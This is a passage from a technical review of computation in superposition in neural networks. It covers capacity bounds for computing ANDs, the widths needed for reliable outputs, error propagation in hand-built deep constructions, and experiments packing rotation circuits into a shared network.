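The other capacities in the literature require the same care. In the table, k is fixed in every row except the last, and the row for deep circuits omits powers of log D.

| Result | Task | What the width leaves out | Capacity at width D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal AND, separate inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | All pairs of m features | Read-off weights | m grows faster than any power of D |
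| Deep circuits (Hänni and colleagues) | A given sparse circuit | Nothing | About D^1.5 features per layer |
| Construction (Adler and Shavit) | Any ordered list of ANDs, k ≤ 2 | Nothing | About D²/log²D ANDs |
| Upper limit (Adler and Shavit) | Any ordered list of ANDs | Nothing | At most about D²/log D ANDs |
| Stored vector (Li and colleagues) | ANDs of stored features | One output unit per AND | m exponential in D/k |

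The figures of D^1.5 and D²/log D call for an explanation, because both concern networks that can pass their results on to further layers. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trace the difference to how accurate the readings must be between layers. When a layer holds many more features than neurons, no linear read-off can bring the typical interference between two features below about 1/√D. The deep networks of Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with correction layers, and the proof for a correction layer requires incoming errors below about D^(1/4)/√m. Combining the two conditions gives

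1/√D < D^(1/4)/√m, and so m < D^1.5.

With 10,000 neurons and a million features, for example, both sides equal 0.01. With ten million features, the permitted error falls to about 0.003, but the AND layer still produces errors of about 0.01. Borobia and colleagues stress that this is a limit of one method of proof and doesn't rule out better networks.

Rounding activations, as Adler and Shavit do, doesn't require such small errors. Each activation only has to be within ¼ of its true value, however many features there are. Borobia and colleagues stored 65,536 features with random directions in 256 neurons. When two features were active, comparing every reading with ½ identified exactly those two in at least 95% of trials. The readings were typically off by 0.088, which is small enough for a yes-or-no decision but far too large for a method that needs errors to shrink as features are added.

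This explains the gap between the two kinds of deep network, but not why universal AND needs so little width. The difference between universal AND and arbitrary lists comes from the size of the family and the uncounted read-off weights. It can't come from exactness, because any ε-linear representation with ε below ½ also becomes exact after rounding.

The result of Li and colleagues seems to contradict Adler and Shavit's more directly, but it applies to networks that gain weights with every added AND. In the regime Li and colleagues study, computing an AND reliably takes no more width than recovering its inputs, and the number of features can grow to about e^(D/2k), where D is the width of the stored vector and k is the number of active features. With 1,000 neurons and ten active features, this formula allows about 5 × 10²¹ features. D doesn't include the output units, however. Each AND has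 its own output unit, which adds D weights for specifying the task, while in Adler and Shavit's networks all the ANDs have to fit into the same D² weights.

For arbitrary lists, the remaining gap is between D²/log²D and D²/log D, a difference of one logarithmic factor. At a width of 10,000, this is a factor of about nine if the constants are equal.

### Does the bound limit pruning and distillation?

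Adler and Shavit infer from their lower bound that compressing a model beyond some limit will reduce its accuracy. They are referring to pruning (removing weights), quantization (storing weights with fewer bits), and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one).

The inference is sound for an architecture that must remain able to learn any list of ANDs. No compression method can shrink every network for a million arbitrary ANDs below about 39 million bits. Lower precision doesn't avoid this limit, which applies to the total number of bits.

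A company that compresses a trained model, however, wants to preserve one function, which might have a much shorter description than most members of its family. The list "feature 1 AND feature 2, feature 3 AND feature 4" and so on has a million entries but takes one line to describe. The combinations that a language model uses may be partly regular too. If it recognises contracts, letters and recipes in each of fifty languages, a list of the three document types and the fifty languages specifies all 150 combinations. Adler and Shavit proved that almost every function in the family needs many bits, so their theorem would apply to a model whose ANDs are as irregular as a random list, but nobody has shown that trained models are like this.

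Adler and Shavit acknowledge the objection for language models and sketch a possible reply. They imagine training the same architecture on many reorderings of a text with r words. If sufficiently different reorderings always produced different functions, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits. They don't attempt a proof, and the premise can't be right for large models. Learning a different function from each reordering of ten trillion words would take about 420 trillion bits (log₂ r!), but a trillion 16-bit parameters hold only 16 trillion. A model that size would probably learn much the same thing from any two thoroughly shuffled texts, namely how common each word is.

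Even if the bound applied to trained models, it might not restrict them much. Adler and Shavit cite a count of about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from the AI company Anthropic. If each feature were the AND of an arbitrary pair, listing the pairs would take about 550 million bits, or 69 megabytes, which is tiny for a language model. The researchers who made the count thought it was probably too low by orders of magnitude. With a thousand times as many features, the list would take about 99 gigabytes, the size of about 50 billion 16-bit parameters, and the bound would begin to matter.

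The same uncertainty also affects Adler and Shavit's conclusion that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. The bound makes the number of parameters an upper limit, and their construction comes close to that limit with weights chosen for the purpose. A trained network with the same number of parameters could compute far fewer features.

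## How wide must a layer be for every output to be right?

The widths for universal AND and for arbitrary lists contain unknown constant factors, so we can't use them to work out whether a task needs 1,000 neurons or 100,000. *The Ball and the Box*, posted by Li and colleagues in October 2026, works out the constants for one simple model. The required width depends on what "right" means, because a layer can get every output right on almost every input and still have a very large expected number of wrong outputs.

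### The model

Each of the m features has a random direction whose D coordinates are drawn from a normal distribution, scaled so that the direction has length about 1. Each input activates k random features, and the layer stores the sum of their directions. Every pair of features has its own output unit, so the parameter-counting bounds don't apply. The unit adds the readings of its two features and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. All units share the same θ, which is the negative of their bias.

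Without interference, the sum would be 2 when both features are on, 1 when one is on and 0 when neither is. Any threshold θ between 1 and 2 would work, and the obvious choice is the midpoint, 3/2. Interference adds roughly normal noise to each reading, with standard deviation σ = √(k/D). With k = 10 active features and D = 1,000 dimensions, σ is 0.1.

Li and colleagues compare two requirements for this layer. The first is that the expected number of wrong outputs tends to zero as k and m/k grow. The second, joint reliability, is that the probability of getting all outputs right tends to one. The first guarantees the second, but the converse fails because the layer computes about m²/2 ANDs from only m readings, so one bad reading can make many ANDs wrong at once.

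With k = 10, m = 10⁶, θ = 3/2 and D = 2,192, the ANDs most at risk have exactly one active input. They fail if the noise in their two readings adds up to more than ½, or 7.4σ. The highest noise among ten active readings is usually about 1.5σ, so an inactive reading would have to be 5.9σ too high to cause an error, and a million readings rarely include one that high. In about one in 3,000 inputs, however, some active feature's reading is 4σ too high. That feature then produces a false AND with each of the roughly 330 inactive features whose readings are more than 3.4σ too high. Such inputs are too rare to affect joint reliability much, but they add a lot to the expected number of errors.

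### The ball and the box

To find the width for a vanishing expected number of errors, we can treat every AND separately. About km ANDs have exactly one active input. The noise in each sum has standard deviation √2·σ, so with θ = 3/2 the chance of an error is roughly exp(−D/(16k)). Multiplying by km gives the expected number of errors, which vanishes once

D > 16k·ln(km).

For joint reliability, we only need the largest active reading and the largest inactive reading. If their sum stays below θ, so does every other sum with one active input. The largest of N standard normal variables is about √(2 ln N), so the condition is

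1 + σ(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m)) < 3/2, or D > 8k(√(ln k) + √(ln m))².

The names come from a plot of these errors, in which each AND with one active input is a point whose coordinates are the noises in its two readings, in units of σ. The points form a grid built from k active noises and about m inactive ones, so they fill a rectangle, the box, that extends to √(2 ln k) in one direction and √(2 ln m) in the other. If all km points were independent, they would instead fill a disc of radius √(2 ln(km)), the ball.

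The corners of the box lie on the circle, but an error depends on the sum of the two coordinates, which is largest on the disc where they are equal. With k = 10 and m = 10⁶, the active and inactive readings at that point are both 4σ too high, for a total of 8.0σ. Ten active readings seldom include one that extreme, so the largest total in the box is only 7.4σ. The required width is proportional to the square of this total, so it is 18% larger for the disc than for the box.

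### Moving the bias

Setting θ at the midpoint leaves a margin of ½ on either side, but the two sides don't need the same margin. About km ANDs have one active input and could wrongly output 1, while only about k²/2 have two active inputs and could wrongly output 0. Raising θ makes errors less likely in the larger group and more likely in the smaller one.

For joint reliability, θ must exceed 1 + σ(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m)). It must also stay below the sum of the two lowest active readings, about 2 − 2σ√(2 ln k). Some θ satisfies both conditions if

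σ(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m)) < 1, or D > 2k(3√(ln k) + √(ln m))².

With k = 10 and m = 10⁶, the best θ is about 1.63, which reduces the width from 2,192 to 1,368. If we balance the two kinds of error in the same way for the expected count, θ is about 1.65 and the width is 1,518.

| Demand | Bias | Width needed | k = 10, m = 10⁶ | Limiting width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors vanish | Midpoint | 16k·ln(km) | 2,579 | 16k·ln m |
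| All outputs right | Midpoint | 8k(√(ln k) + √(ln m))² | 2,192 | 8k·ln m |
| Expected errors vanish | Optimized | 4k(√(ln(km)) + √(2 ln k))² | 1,518 | 4k·ln m |
| All outputs right | Optimized | 2k(3√(ln k) + √(ln m))² | 1,368 | 2k·ln m |

In the limit, the best θ approaches 2. This doubles the margin for ANDs with one active input and so cuts the width to a quarter.

The limiting widths apply when ln k is negligible next to ln m. For k = 10 and m = 10⁶, they would be 2,210, 1,105, 553 and 276 dimensions. The last, for joint reliability with the best bias, is too small by a factor of five. Although ln k is only a sixth of ln m, the formula for this width takes the square root of each and multiplies √(ln k) by three, so noise in the active readings contributes more than noise in the inactive ones. With ten active features, the formula comes within 10% of its limit, 2k·ln m, only when m reaches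 about 10³⁸⁰⁰. When ln m is close to ln k, all four widths are instead about 32k·ln k.

The same limit can greatly exaggerate how many features fit. For 1,000 dimensions and ten active features, the full formula allows about 570 features, fewer than the number of dimensions, while the limit gives 5 × 10²¹. Computing ANDs directly can also take more width than recovering the features, although it takes no more in the limit. For k = 10 and m = 10⁶, recovering every feature with its own threshold unit takes about 548 dimensions, compared with 1,368 for computing ANDs directly.

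Even the full formulas are large-k approximations. For ten active readings, √(2 ln k) puts the highest noise at 2.15σ, well above the usual 1.5σ. Li and colleagues use more accurate normal quantiles when they study the transition closely, and doing so here moves the centre of the transition for the best bias from 1,368 dimensions to about 740. At that centre, the predicted chance that every output is right is only about 15%, at least for large k. The figures for k = 10 are therefore rough guides to the width.

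### What the simulations found

The simulations cover 64 to 1,024 active features, with up to a trillion features in total in the main comparisons. A trillion directions of this length are too many to store, so Li and colleagues derived the exact joint distribution of the readings and sample from that instead. Their program draws only the k active readings and the most extreme inactive ones, which are enough to determine whether every AND is right.

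The success rate depended heavily on the bias. With k = 1,024, m = 1,024⁴ (about 1.1 trillion) and 369,072 dimensions, every AND was right in 3,984 of 4,096 trials with the bias chosen for joint reliability, 3,912 with the bias chosen for the expected count, and two with the midpoint bias.

The transition is gradual. At its calculated centre, which is 273,387 dimensions for k = 1,024, all outputs were right in 15.5% of trials, close to the predicted 15.4%. The same theory predicts that 99% reliability requires 1.54 times the central width at k = 1,024 and 2.2 times the central width at k = 64.

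To separate the two demands, the team fixed the bias at the midpoint and increased m. With a trillion features and 1.2 times the central width for this bias, every output was right in 96% of trials, but the expected number of errors was 2.3. With 1,024⁶⁴ features and 1.5 times the central width, all 4,096 trials were free of errors, but the expected number of errors was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The second case is only a test of the mathematics, because no network will have 10¹⁹³ features. At more plausible sizes, the choice of bias matters more than which demand is used.

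Rare failures also make the expected number of errors hard to measure. With 369,072 dimensions and the bias chosen for joint reliability, the trials gave an estimate of 0.063 errors with a standard error of 0.011, but the exact value is 0.327.

Average accuracy is even less informative. At 273,387 dimensions, 85% of trials contained at least one error, but the expected fraction of wrong outputs was only 7 × 10⁻²². The fraction is so small because nearly all ANDs have no active input and are easy to get right. Li and colleagues prove that it approaches zero whenever D/k grows, regardless of the number of features.

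### Could a better read-off need less width?

Below the optimized width for joint reliability, every rule that gives all ANDs the same pair of weights and the same bias fails with probability tending to one, even if it chooses the bias after seeing the readings. But each AND could have its own weights, adjusted for the accidental overlap between its two directions. Li and colleagues prove that such adjustments don't lower the threshold for the expected number of errors, but they have no such proof for joint reliability. Showing that each adjusted AND has a certain chance of failing wouldn't be enough to prove it, because the failures might all occur on the same few inputs.

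A different way of storing the features can use fewer dimensions. Number the features from 1 to m, and let p(y) be the product of (y − l)² over the active features l. Then p(i) is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 if it isn't, so features i and j are both active exactly when p(i) + p(j) < ½. This sum is linear in the coefficients of p, so one threshold unit can compute each AND from 2k stored numbers. With ten active features out of a million, that is 20 numbers, but some could be as large as 10¹²⁰. Storing features along random directions therefore requires a width of order k·ln m, but the AND task itself doesn't. It remains open whether a better choice of directions could reduce the width without such extreme numbers.

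### From the model to real networks

These guarantees apply to inputs chosen independently of the directions. For every output to be right on every input with k active features, a layer with midpoint biases needs a width of order k²·ln m. Garg and colleagues found a similar requirement for reading stored features.

The model also has only one layer, and its outputs don't have to fit into another shared vector. If each of the 500 billion possible ANDs had its own random direction, storing the 45 true ANDs produced by ten active features would take about 4,600 dimensions by the formula for expected errors, more than three times the width of the original vector. A real layer would probably carry other information too. If the features being read made up only a quarter of everything active, the required width would quadruple, from 1,368 to about 5,500.

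Moreover, training doesn't produce random directions. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 matrices from released models and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into learned feature directions. Even with the best linear read-off, the mean squared interference was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum, which random directions almost reach. An extra 20% spread evenly over all readings would raise the required width by about 20%. But the excess comes from some features having less room than others, and whether every output is right depends on the worst readings, so the required width could rise by more.

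Finally, the model activates features independently of their meaning, whereas real features tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Related words received overlapping directions, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". This interference helps reconstruction because the two words often appear together. It could harm the computation of their AND, because a passage with "December" but not "Christmas" would also raise the reading for "Christmas" and bring the sum closer to a false positive. Li and colleagues leave joint reliability for correlated or learned directions as an open problem.

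## How do errors grow when many circuits share a deep network?

In a deep network that computes in superposition, each layer receives the previous layer's errors and can double them. Hänni and colleagues deal with this by rounding every feature back to 0 or 1 between steps. Later work embeds whole small networks, whose values can be any number, and relies on ReLUs to keep noise from spreading through the parts of the network that aren't in use.

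### Layers that correct errors

Hänni and colleagues consider Boolean circuits with L layers of m logic gates each, where each gate takes at most two inputs from the previous layer. For each layer of the circuit, the network has one AND layer, which makes the outputs of all m gates readable, and one correction layer.

The correction layer computes D sums. Each feature enters each sum with probability 1/√(Dk) and a random sign, so it enters about √(D/k) of them. The layer then rounds every sum to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. The rounding function is a staircase of four steps, each built from two ReLUs. The step from 0 to 1, for example, is

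3·ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3·ReLU(x − ⅔),

which equals 0 for x up to ⅓ and 1 from ⅔ upwards. Without noise, every sum is a whole number, and few sums go beyond ±2 because three active features rarely meet in the same one. So if the noise in a sum is less than ⅓, rounding removes all of it.

To read a feature, we average the rounded sums it entered, after restoring their signs. If D is a million and k is 4, each feature enters about 500 sums, and the other active features together enter only about one of those. The reading is therefore typically off by about 1/500, or √(k/D) in general. The size of the incoming errors doesn't matter, as long as rounding removed them.

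Whether it does depends on the number of features. About m/√(Dk) features enter each sum, nearly all of them off, and each brings the error in its reading. If these errors are about √(k/D) and have random signs, the noise in a sum has mean square

(m/√(Dk)) · (k/D) = m√k / D^1.5.

For fixed k, this stays small only if m is well below D^1.5, hence the limit of about D^1.5 features per layer.

At realistic sizes, the capacity is much lower than this formula suggests. With a million sums, D^1.5 is a billion. But for all the sums to round correctly with k = 4, the noise must have a standard deviation of about 1/15 or less, which limits m to about two million. Rounding takes eight million ReLUs, so this layer has more ReLUs than features. The final averaging would tolerate some wrongly rounded sums, so the true limit is somewhat higher, but still far below a billion.

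Hänni and colleagues state in their theorem on deep circuits that a network of width about m^(2/3)·k², up to powers of log m, can emulate a sparse circuit of width m whose depth is any fixed power of m. For a network of width D, that is about D^1.5/k³ features per layer. The paper supports the theorem with a three-sentence sketch and has no formal version of it. The correction layer has a detailed proof, although one version breaks off mid-sentence before a second version completes it. The proof for AND layers relies on an unproved claim that any list of pairs splits into a few well-behaved parts.

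The theorem also applies only to inputs that turn on at most k gates in every layer of the circuit. This rules out most circuits with many NOR gates, which output 1 when both their inputs are off. Even on the remaining inputs, the network may fail for a negligible fraction, meaning one that shrinks faster than any power of m. This exception is probably unnecessary for fixed k, because there are then only about mᵏ sparse inputs, few enough for one random choice of weights to work on all of them.

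Rounding also requires features that are either 0 or 1, since it would turn a value of 0.7 into 1. Trained networks may still do something similar. Borobia and colleagues cite perturbation experiments that found signs of feature-specific error correction in large language models.

### From logic gates to small networks

In October 2024, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *Circuits in Superposition*, a post that extended the theory from logic gates to whole neural networks. It describes how to pack T small networks, here called circuits, into one large network. The circuits have unrelated tasks. Each has width d, and at most z of them are active on any input. The values inside a circuit don't have to be sparse or binary.

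If every circuit had its own neurons, a network of width D would have room for D/d circuits. Apollo Research argued that sharing neurons raises the limit to about D²/(zd²), up to logarithmic factors. This limit would then grow with the number of weights, about D² per layer.

The post represents each circuit neuron by about log D network neurons and averages them to recover that neuron's value. Its error calculation is sound for one layer, but for deeper networks it wrongly assumes that a small error in one layer leads to a small error in the next. The weights that write results back for the next layer add up the outputs of all T circuits. An inactive circuit should contribute nothing, but noise on its neurons makes its output slightly wrong, and the sum includes a great many inactive circuits.

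A comment under the post reported that the noise grows too much from layer to layer. A sequel in June 2025 presented a corrected construction, and Apollo Research added a note to the original post saying that the mistakes don't change the high-level conclusions much.

### How the corrected construction shares neurons

The sequel works with plain networks of L layers. Suppose 2,500 circuits of width 10 share a network of width 10,000, and four of the circuits are active. Together, the circuits have 25,000 neurons per layer, two and a half times as many as the network.

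The construction assumes that every neuron in an inactive circuit outputs zero, even when the circuit's inputs contain small errors. A neuron with a bias of −½, for example, outputs zero for any input up to ½. Adding an on-off switch, which takes two extra neurons, gives this property to a circuit that lacks it. The sequel also assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, so that their errors don't systematically add up.

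The construction divides the network's neurons into d groups of D/d, here ten groups of 1,000. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second neuron into the second group, and so on. This way, neurons of the same circuit, which often activate together, never share a network neuron.

Each circuit neuron is spread over S network neurons within its group. All S receive the same input weights for that circuit, and the circuit neuron's value is the average of their activations. Any two circuits may share at most one network neuron per group. With S = 10, another active circuit can therefore shift this average by at most a tenth of its own activation.

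Evenly spaced neurons make this rule easy to follow. For S = 4, one circuit could use neurons 0, 7, 14 and 21, and another 0, 11, 22 and 33. They share only neuron 0, because the first three multiples of 7 and the first three multiples of 11 don't overlap. Circuits with the same spacing share no neurons. The construction reshuffles the assignment at every layer so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with one another.

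The rule also limits the number of circuits, T. A group of D/d neurons contains about (D/d)²/2 pairs, each circuit uses about S²/2 of them, and no two circuits can use the same pair. So T can't be much more than D²/(S²d²), which is 10,000 in the example.

### Where the errors come from

The simplest error is **embedding overlap**, in which an active circuit spills into others that share its neurons. Two circuits share a neuron in a given group with probability of about S²d/D. When they do, one adds 1/S of its activation to the other's reading. The mean square error from one active circuit is therefore

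(S²d/D) · (1/S²) = d/D,

if the circuits' activations have a size of about 1. S cancels out, so spreading a circuit neuron over more network neurons prevents rare large errors without reducing the typical one. With z active circuits, the typical error in an inactive circuit is √(zd/D), or 0.063 in the example. For an active circuit, only the other z − 1 matter.

The **propagation error** is usually larger, and it comes mainly from inactive circuits. Switching a circuit off sets its activations to zero, but its weights remain in the network. Embedding overlap adds a little noise to the circuit's readings. At each layer, the weights multiply this noise, and some of it ends up on neurons that an active circuit is using.

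One inactive circuit contributes very little. Its readings have a mean square error of zd/D, and a fraction d/D of this reaches a given active circuit. But there are almost T inactive circuits, so the total is

T · (d/D) · (zd/D) = zTd²/D².

In the example this is 0.01, for a typical error of 0.1.

Propagation errors first appear in layer 2. The network's builder can choose how the inputs enter it, and so can apply each circuit's first weights before the circuits share any neurons. Layer 1 therefore has only overlap errors. In layer 2, each circuit's inputs come from shared neurons for the first time, so the weights of inactive circuits multiply the noise in those inputs. An experiment with only one computational layer does not show this problem unless the experimenter adds noise to the inputs.

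The construction works only because inactive circuits pass very little noise to one another. If every neuron let noise through, the mean square of the noise would grow by a factor of Td/D = 2.5 per layer, and by layer 7 the noise would be as large as the signal. But neurons that belong only to inactive circuits stay at zero, because the noise is too weak to switch them on. Only neurons that an active circuit uses let noise through. In the example, these are about 4% of the network, which reduces the growth factor from 2.5 to 0.1. The noise in inactive circuits therefore stays close to its level in layer 1.

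An active circuit's neurons must be on, so they pass on errors along with the signal. Each layer adds an error with mean square zTd²/D², and these errors are roughly independent, so the total error grows with the square root of the depth. The table gives the largest term in each case.

| Layer | Inactive circuits | Active circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(zd/D) = 0.063 | √((z − 1)d/D) = 0.055 |
| 2 | √(zd/D) = 0.063 | √(zTd²/D²) = 0.10 |
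| 10 | √(zd/D) = 0.063 | √(9zTd²/D²) = 0.30 |

Square-root growth also requires that active circuits don't amplify the errors they receive. The sequel left out this condition, and *Rotations in Superposition* (2025), by the same authors, added it after they tested the construction on a hand-coded network.

The last source is the **ReLU activation error**, which occurs when interference wrongly switches a neuron on or off. It adds nothing to the estimate, because the other two terms already count the full interference and the ReLU makes the resulting error smaller than that. For example, if a neuron's input should be 0.05 and interference adds −0.2, the neuron outputs 0 and the error is only 0.05. If the input should be −0.05 and interference adds 0.2, the neuron outputs 0.15 instead of 0, so the error is 0.15.

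The argument suggests that each circuit in a real network would use only a small fraction of the neurons, since every neuron that carries a circuit's signal also lets in noise. Many neurons could still be active at once. For example, two ReLUs can form the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat below 0 and above 1, so above 1 it blocks small amounts of noise even though both neurons are on.

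### How many circuits fit

For the average error to be small, zTd²/D² must be small, so T can be at most about D²/(zd²). This agrees with the original post. The limit is lower if every active circuit has to work on every input. There are roughly Tᶻ ways to choose the active circuits, and the largest of that many normally distributed errors is about √(2z ln T) times the typical one. The worst error then stays small only if z²T·ln(T)·d²/D² is small, which gives

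T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

up to logarithms. The calculation treats the errors on different inputs as independent, which is only approximately true because the assignment of neurons is the same for all of them.

The rule about shared neurons leads to the same limit. In the worst case, all z active circuits share a neuron with the same other circuit and together shift its reading by z/S. S therefore has to be several times z, and T can't be much more than D²/(S²d²).

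Since each circuit has d² weights per layer, the limit means that all the circuits together can have at most about 1/z² as many weights as the network. For z = 1, this is close to the most any construction could achieve, because the network's weights have to specify all the circuits' weights.

The logarithms matter a lot at moderate widths. With D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 4, D²/(z²d²) is 62,500. But if the worst error on any circuit neuron in layer 2 has to stay below half of a typical activation, only about 1,100 circuits fit by the same estimate, barely more than the 1,000 that could each have their own neurons. At ten times the width, about 69,000 circuits fit, compared with 10,000 with their own neurons.

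A layer can store the activations of far more circuits than it can compute. *Some costs of superposition* estimates that a layer of D neurons can store about e^(D/8k) features when k are active at once. Four active circuits of width 10 have up to 40 active neurons, so a layer of 10,000 neurons could store the activations of about 3.7 trillion circuits. As with ANDs, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with the layer's width, while the number it can compute grows only about quadratically.

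For fixed d, the limit of order D² is higher than the Boolean construction's D^1.5 because the two constructions spread their values over different numbers of neurons. The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues uses about √(D/k) sums per feature, which reduces the errors to about √(k/D) but exposes each sum to noise from many features. Here S needs to be only a few times z, so each neuron collects noise from far fewer circuit neurons. But one active circuit can cause an error as large as 1/S, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

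The circuits in this calculation are also independent of one another. The original post suggested that later circuits could take the outputs of earlier ones as their inputs, but the sequel says that its limit might not apply directly to circuits that interact.

### A construction without errors

A network can avoid errors altogether if exactly one circuit is active at a time. Alex Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) constructs such a network, which holds D²/d² circuits. This is the general limit for z = 1 without the logarithmic factors.

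Gibson divides the D neurons into D/d blocks of d neurons each and assigns every circuit one of the (D/d)² ordered pairs of blocks, (i, j). The circuit's input starts in block i. The weights from block i to block j are the circuit's own first-layer weights, so block j receives exactly the right values. Block i also sends values to every other block, but a large negative bias keeps those blocks at zero. The next layer sends the result from block j back to block i in the same way, using the circuit's second-layer weights, and the values keep moving between the two blocks until the circuit finishes.

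The circuits share neurons but not weights, because at each layer the d × d weights between two blocks belong to a single circuit. All the other blocks are exactly zero, so no noise arises at any depth.

To silence the right blocks, the network has to carry a label for the active circuit through every layer. The simplest label uses one neuron per block for i and one per block for j, which adds 2D/d neurons. Gibson reduces this by writing one of the two block numbers in binary whenever that number is needed only to silence the other blocks. The total width is then D + D/d + log₂(D/d), with the logarithm rounded up. Two more layers move the input into its first block and the output out of its last block.

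Gibson tested a version with the simpler label on 16,384 random one-layer circuits of width 8. The network had 1,280 neurons, 1,024 for the blocks and 256 for the label, whereas separate circuits would need 131,072 neurons. The binary label would reduce the network's total to 1,159. A wide network of this kind would hold about three quarters as many ten-layer circuits of this width as a simple parameter count allows.

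Gibson prefers exact constructions because a layer can greatly amplify the noise it receives. Formulas that allow noise between layers therefore tend to hide large constants, whereas this construction gives definite sizes.

The label is possible because the rules of the task let the builder choose how each circuit's input enters the network, and this freedom creates a loophole. As noted in the discussion under the post, the input could also carry a binary code for all of the circuit's weights. The network would then only have to be a general simulator that follows the code, and the number of circuits would no longer depend on how much the network's own weights can hold. Requiring circuits to be very deep relative to the network's width would restrict this trick, but a participant in the discussion called that a hacky fix.

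The main limitation is that only one circuit can be active at a time. If circuits (1, 2) and (3, 4) run together, blocks 2 and 4 both have to be open, so the values in block 1 also reach block 4 through the weights of a third circuit, (1, 4). Gibson hopes the idea will be useful for larger z but says the construction doesn't directly generalise.

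## Do hand-built networks perform as the theory predicts?

Hand-built networks follow the error theory only while their errors are small, and the errors soon become large in networks small enough to run on a laptop. The main test, *Rotations in Superposition* (December 2025), packs 557 small circuits into a network with room for 250 separate ones. The average circuit produces useful output for three or four layers. A second test, from July 2026, compares hand-written and trained weights on memorised facts.

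### A circuit that rotates a vector

Each circuit takes a two-dimensional vector of length 1 and rotates it by the same angle in each of five layers, so the correct answer at every layer is easy to calculate. The team drew a random angle for each circuit.

Plain rotations don't suit the theory, which needs an inactive circuit to output zero even when a little noise reaches it. A rotation turns a small input into an equally small output. The team therefore gave each circuit an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it isn't, and made the rotation depend on it. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

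ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

When α is 1, this equals ReLU(r + 1) − 1, which is r because r is never below −1. When α is 0, the ReLU receives r − 1 and outputs 0 unless the noise in r exceeds 1.

The on-indicator also has to survive noise. Its value in the next layer is

ReLU(2α − ½) − ReLU(2α − 3/2),

which is 0 for α up to ¼ and 1 from ¾ upwards. (The post prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its weights match this version.) A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would also keep 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. But it would double any shortfall in an active circuit's indicator at every layer, so an error of 0.01 would grow to 0.32 after five layers.

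Each circuit has width d = 4, with two neurons for the indicator and two for the vector. The large network has D = 1,000 neurons per layer, in four groups of 250, and spreads each circuit neuron over S = 6 neurons. The team chose T = 557 circuits because that was the most its allocation method could fit without any two circuits sharing more than one neuron per group. Each neuron in the large network serves about 13 circuits on average.

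### The assumption that had to change

The theory being tested, from the June 2025 sequel *Circuits in Superposition 2*, assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. The rotation circuits break this assumption because they all contain the same on-indicator. Averaged over all circuits, every neuron receives a weight of 2 from the first indicator neuron and −2 from the second.

Noise from inactive circuits then no longer cancels. If 557 circuits each contribute an error of size 1, the total is typically about 24 when the signs are random, but 557 when they all agree.

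To solve this, the team split each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and the circuit's deviation from that average. The deviations enter the network as before. The average enters through a separate matrix, with positive weights on the connections that circuits use and small negative weights on the rest, balanced so that interference between circuits averages to zero.

The new version also needs all circuits to have the same biases in a given layer, because the network applies one bias to a whole group of neurons. Rescaling a circuit's weights can often make its biases match. The team had to extend the error formula too, partly by guessing that the averaged weights produce errors in the same way as the deviations. When they checked this numerically, they found differences of up to 50%.

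### Where the circuits fail

The team measured the distance between the correct vector and the one it read from the network. The baseline is a distance of 1, the result of always answering with the zero vector. This baseline is lenient, because a vector of the right length that points 59° away from the correct one still beats it.

The team tested each of the 557 circuits as the only active one. With two or three active, it tested 55,700 random combinations, so the worst errors in those cases could be somewhat larger than the ones it found. The table shows where the errors reach the baseline, along with the mean square error that the team's formula gives for the layer where the average circuit fails.

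| Active circuits | Average circuit fails in | Predicted mean square error there | First circuit fails in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 5 | 0.03 | Layer 3 |
| 2 | Layer 4 | 0.36 | Layer 2 |
| 3 | Layer 4 | 0.70 | Layer 1 |

The baseline corresponds to a mean square error of 1. With one active circuit, the true error in layer 5 is therefore more than thirty times the predicted error. With three, the two errors are much closer, but only because the theory predicts that the circuits will be nearly useless by that layer.

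The formula behind these predictions contains constants that the capacity estimate leaves out. For an active circuit in layer l, the mean square error is about

(l − 1)·T·q²·(9z − 8) + 9l·q·(z − 1),

where z is the number of active circuits and q = d/D − 1/(ST), or 0.0037 here. The first term is the propagation error, and the second is the embedding overlap between active circuits. The 9 comes mostly from the on-indicator. A circuit's rotated vector has length 1 and contributes 1 to the mean square, but the indicator also sends a signal of 2 to both vector neurons, which contributes 2² + 2² = 8. So most of the interference comes from the signal that switches circuits on.

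We can see from the same numbers why three active circuits can fail in the first layer. If another active circuit shares neurons with the one we are reading, it adds a vector of length up to 2√2 + 1, or 3.8. Averaging over six neurons reduces this to 0.64, which is below the baseline, but two such circuits can add 1.28. Any two circuits share neurons about 13% of the time, so both of the others overlap with a given circuit in nearly 2% of cases. A larger S would reduce these errors, but the allocation method doesn't allow one at this width.

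### How noise takes over

The theory predicts that the mean square error grows in proportion to depth. In the experiment it grew faster, because the noise switched on neurons that should have been off.

Normally, only the neurons of active circuits carry noise forward, and each circuit uses 2.4% of the network. Once noise pushes other neurons past their thresholds, they also pass on noise and switch on still more neurons. The team calls this runaway process a "seizure". If every neuron were on, the mean square of the noise would grow by a factor of about Td/D = 2.2 per layer, even before counting the circuits' own weights, some of which are larger than 2.

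The team thinks seizures start in the on-indicators of inactive circuits, and a rough count supports this. An active circuit that shares neurons with an inactive one raises the inactive one's indicator reading by 1/6, which the step function removes. Two active circuits can raise the reading to 1/3, above the cutoff of 1/4. With two circuits active, this should happen to roughly ten of the 555 inactive ones in the first layer. With three active, about one inactive circuit should overlap with all of them and reach a reading of 1/2, which the step function leaves unchanged, so that circuit stays half on.

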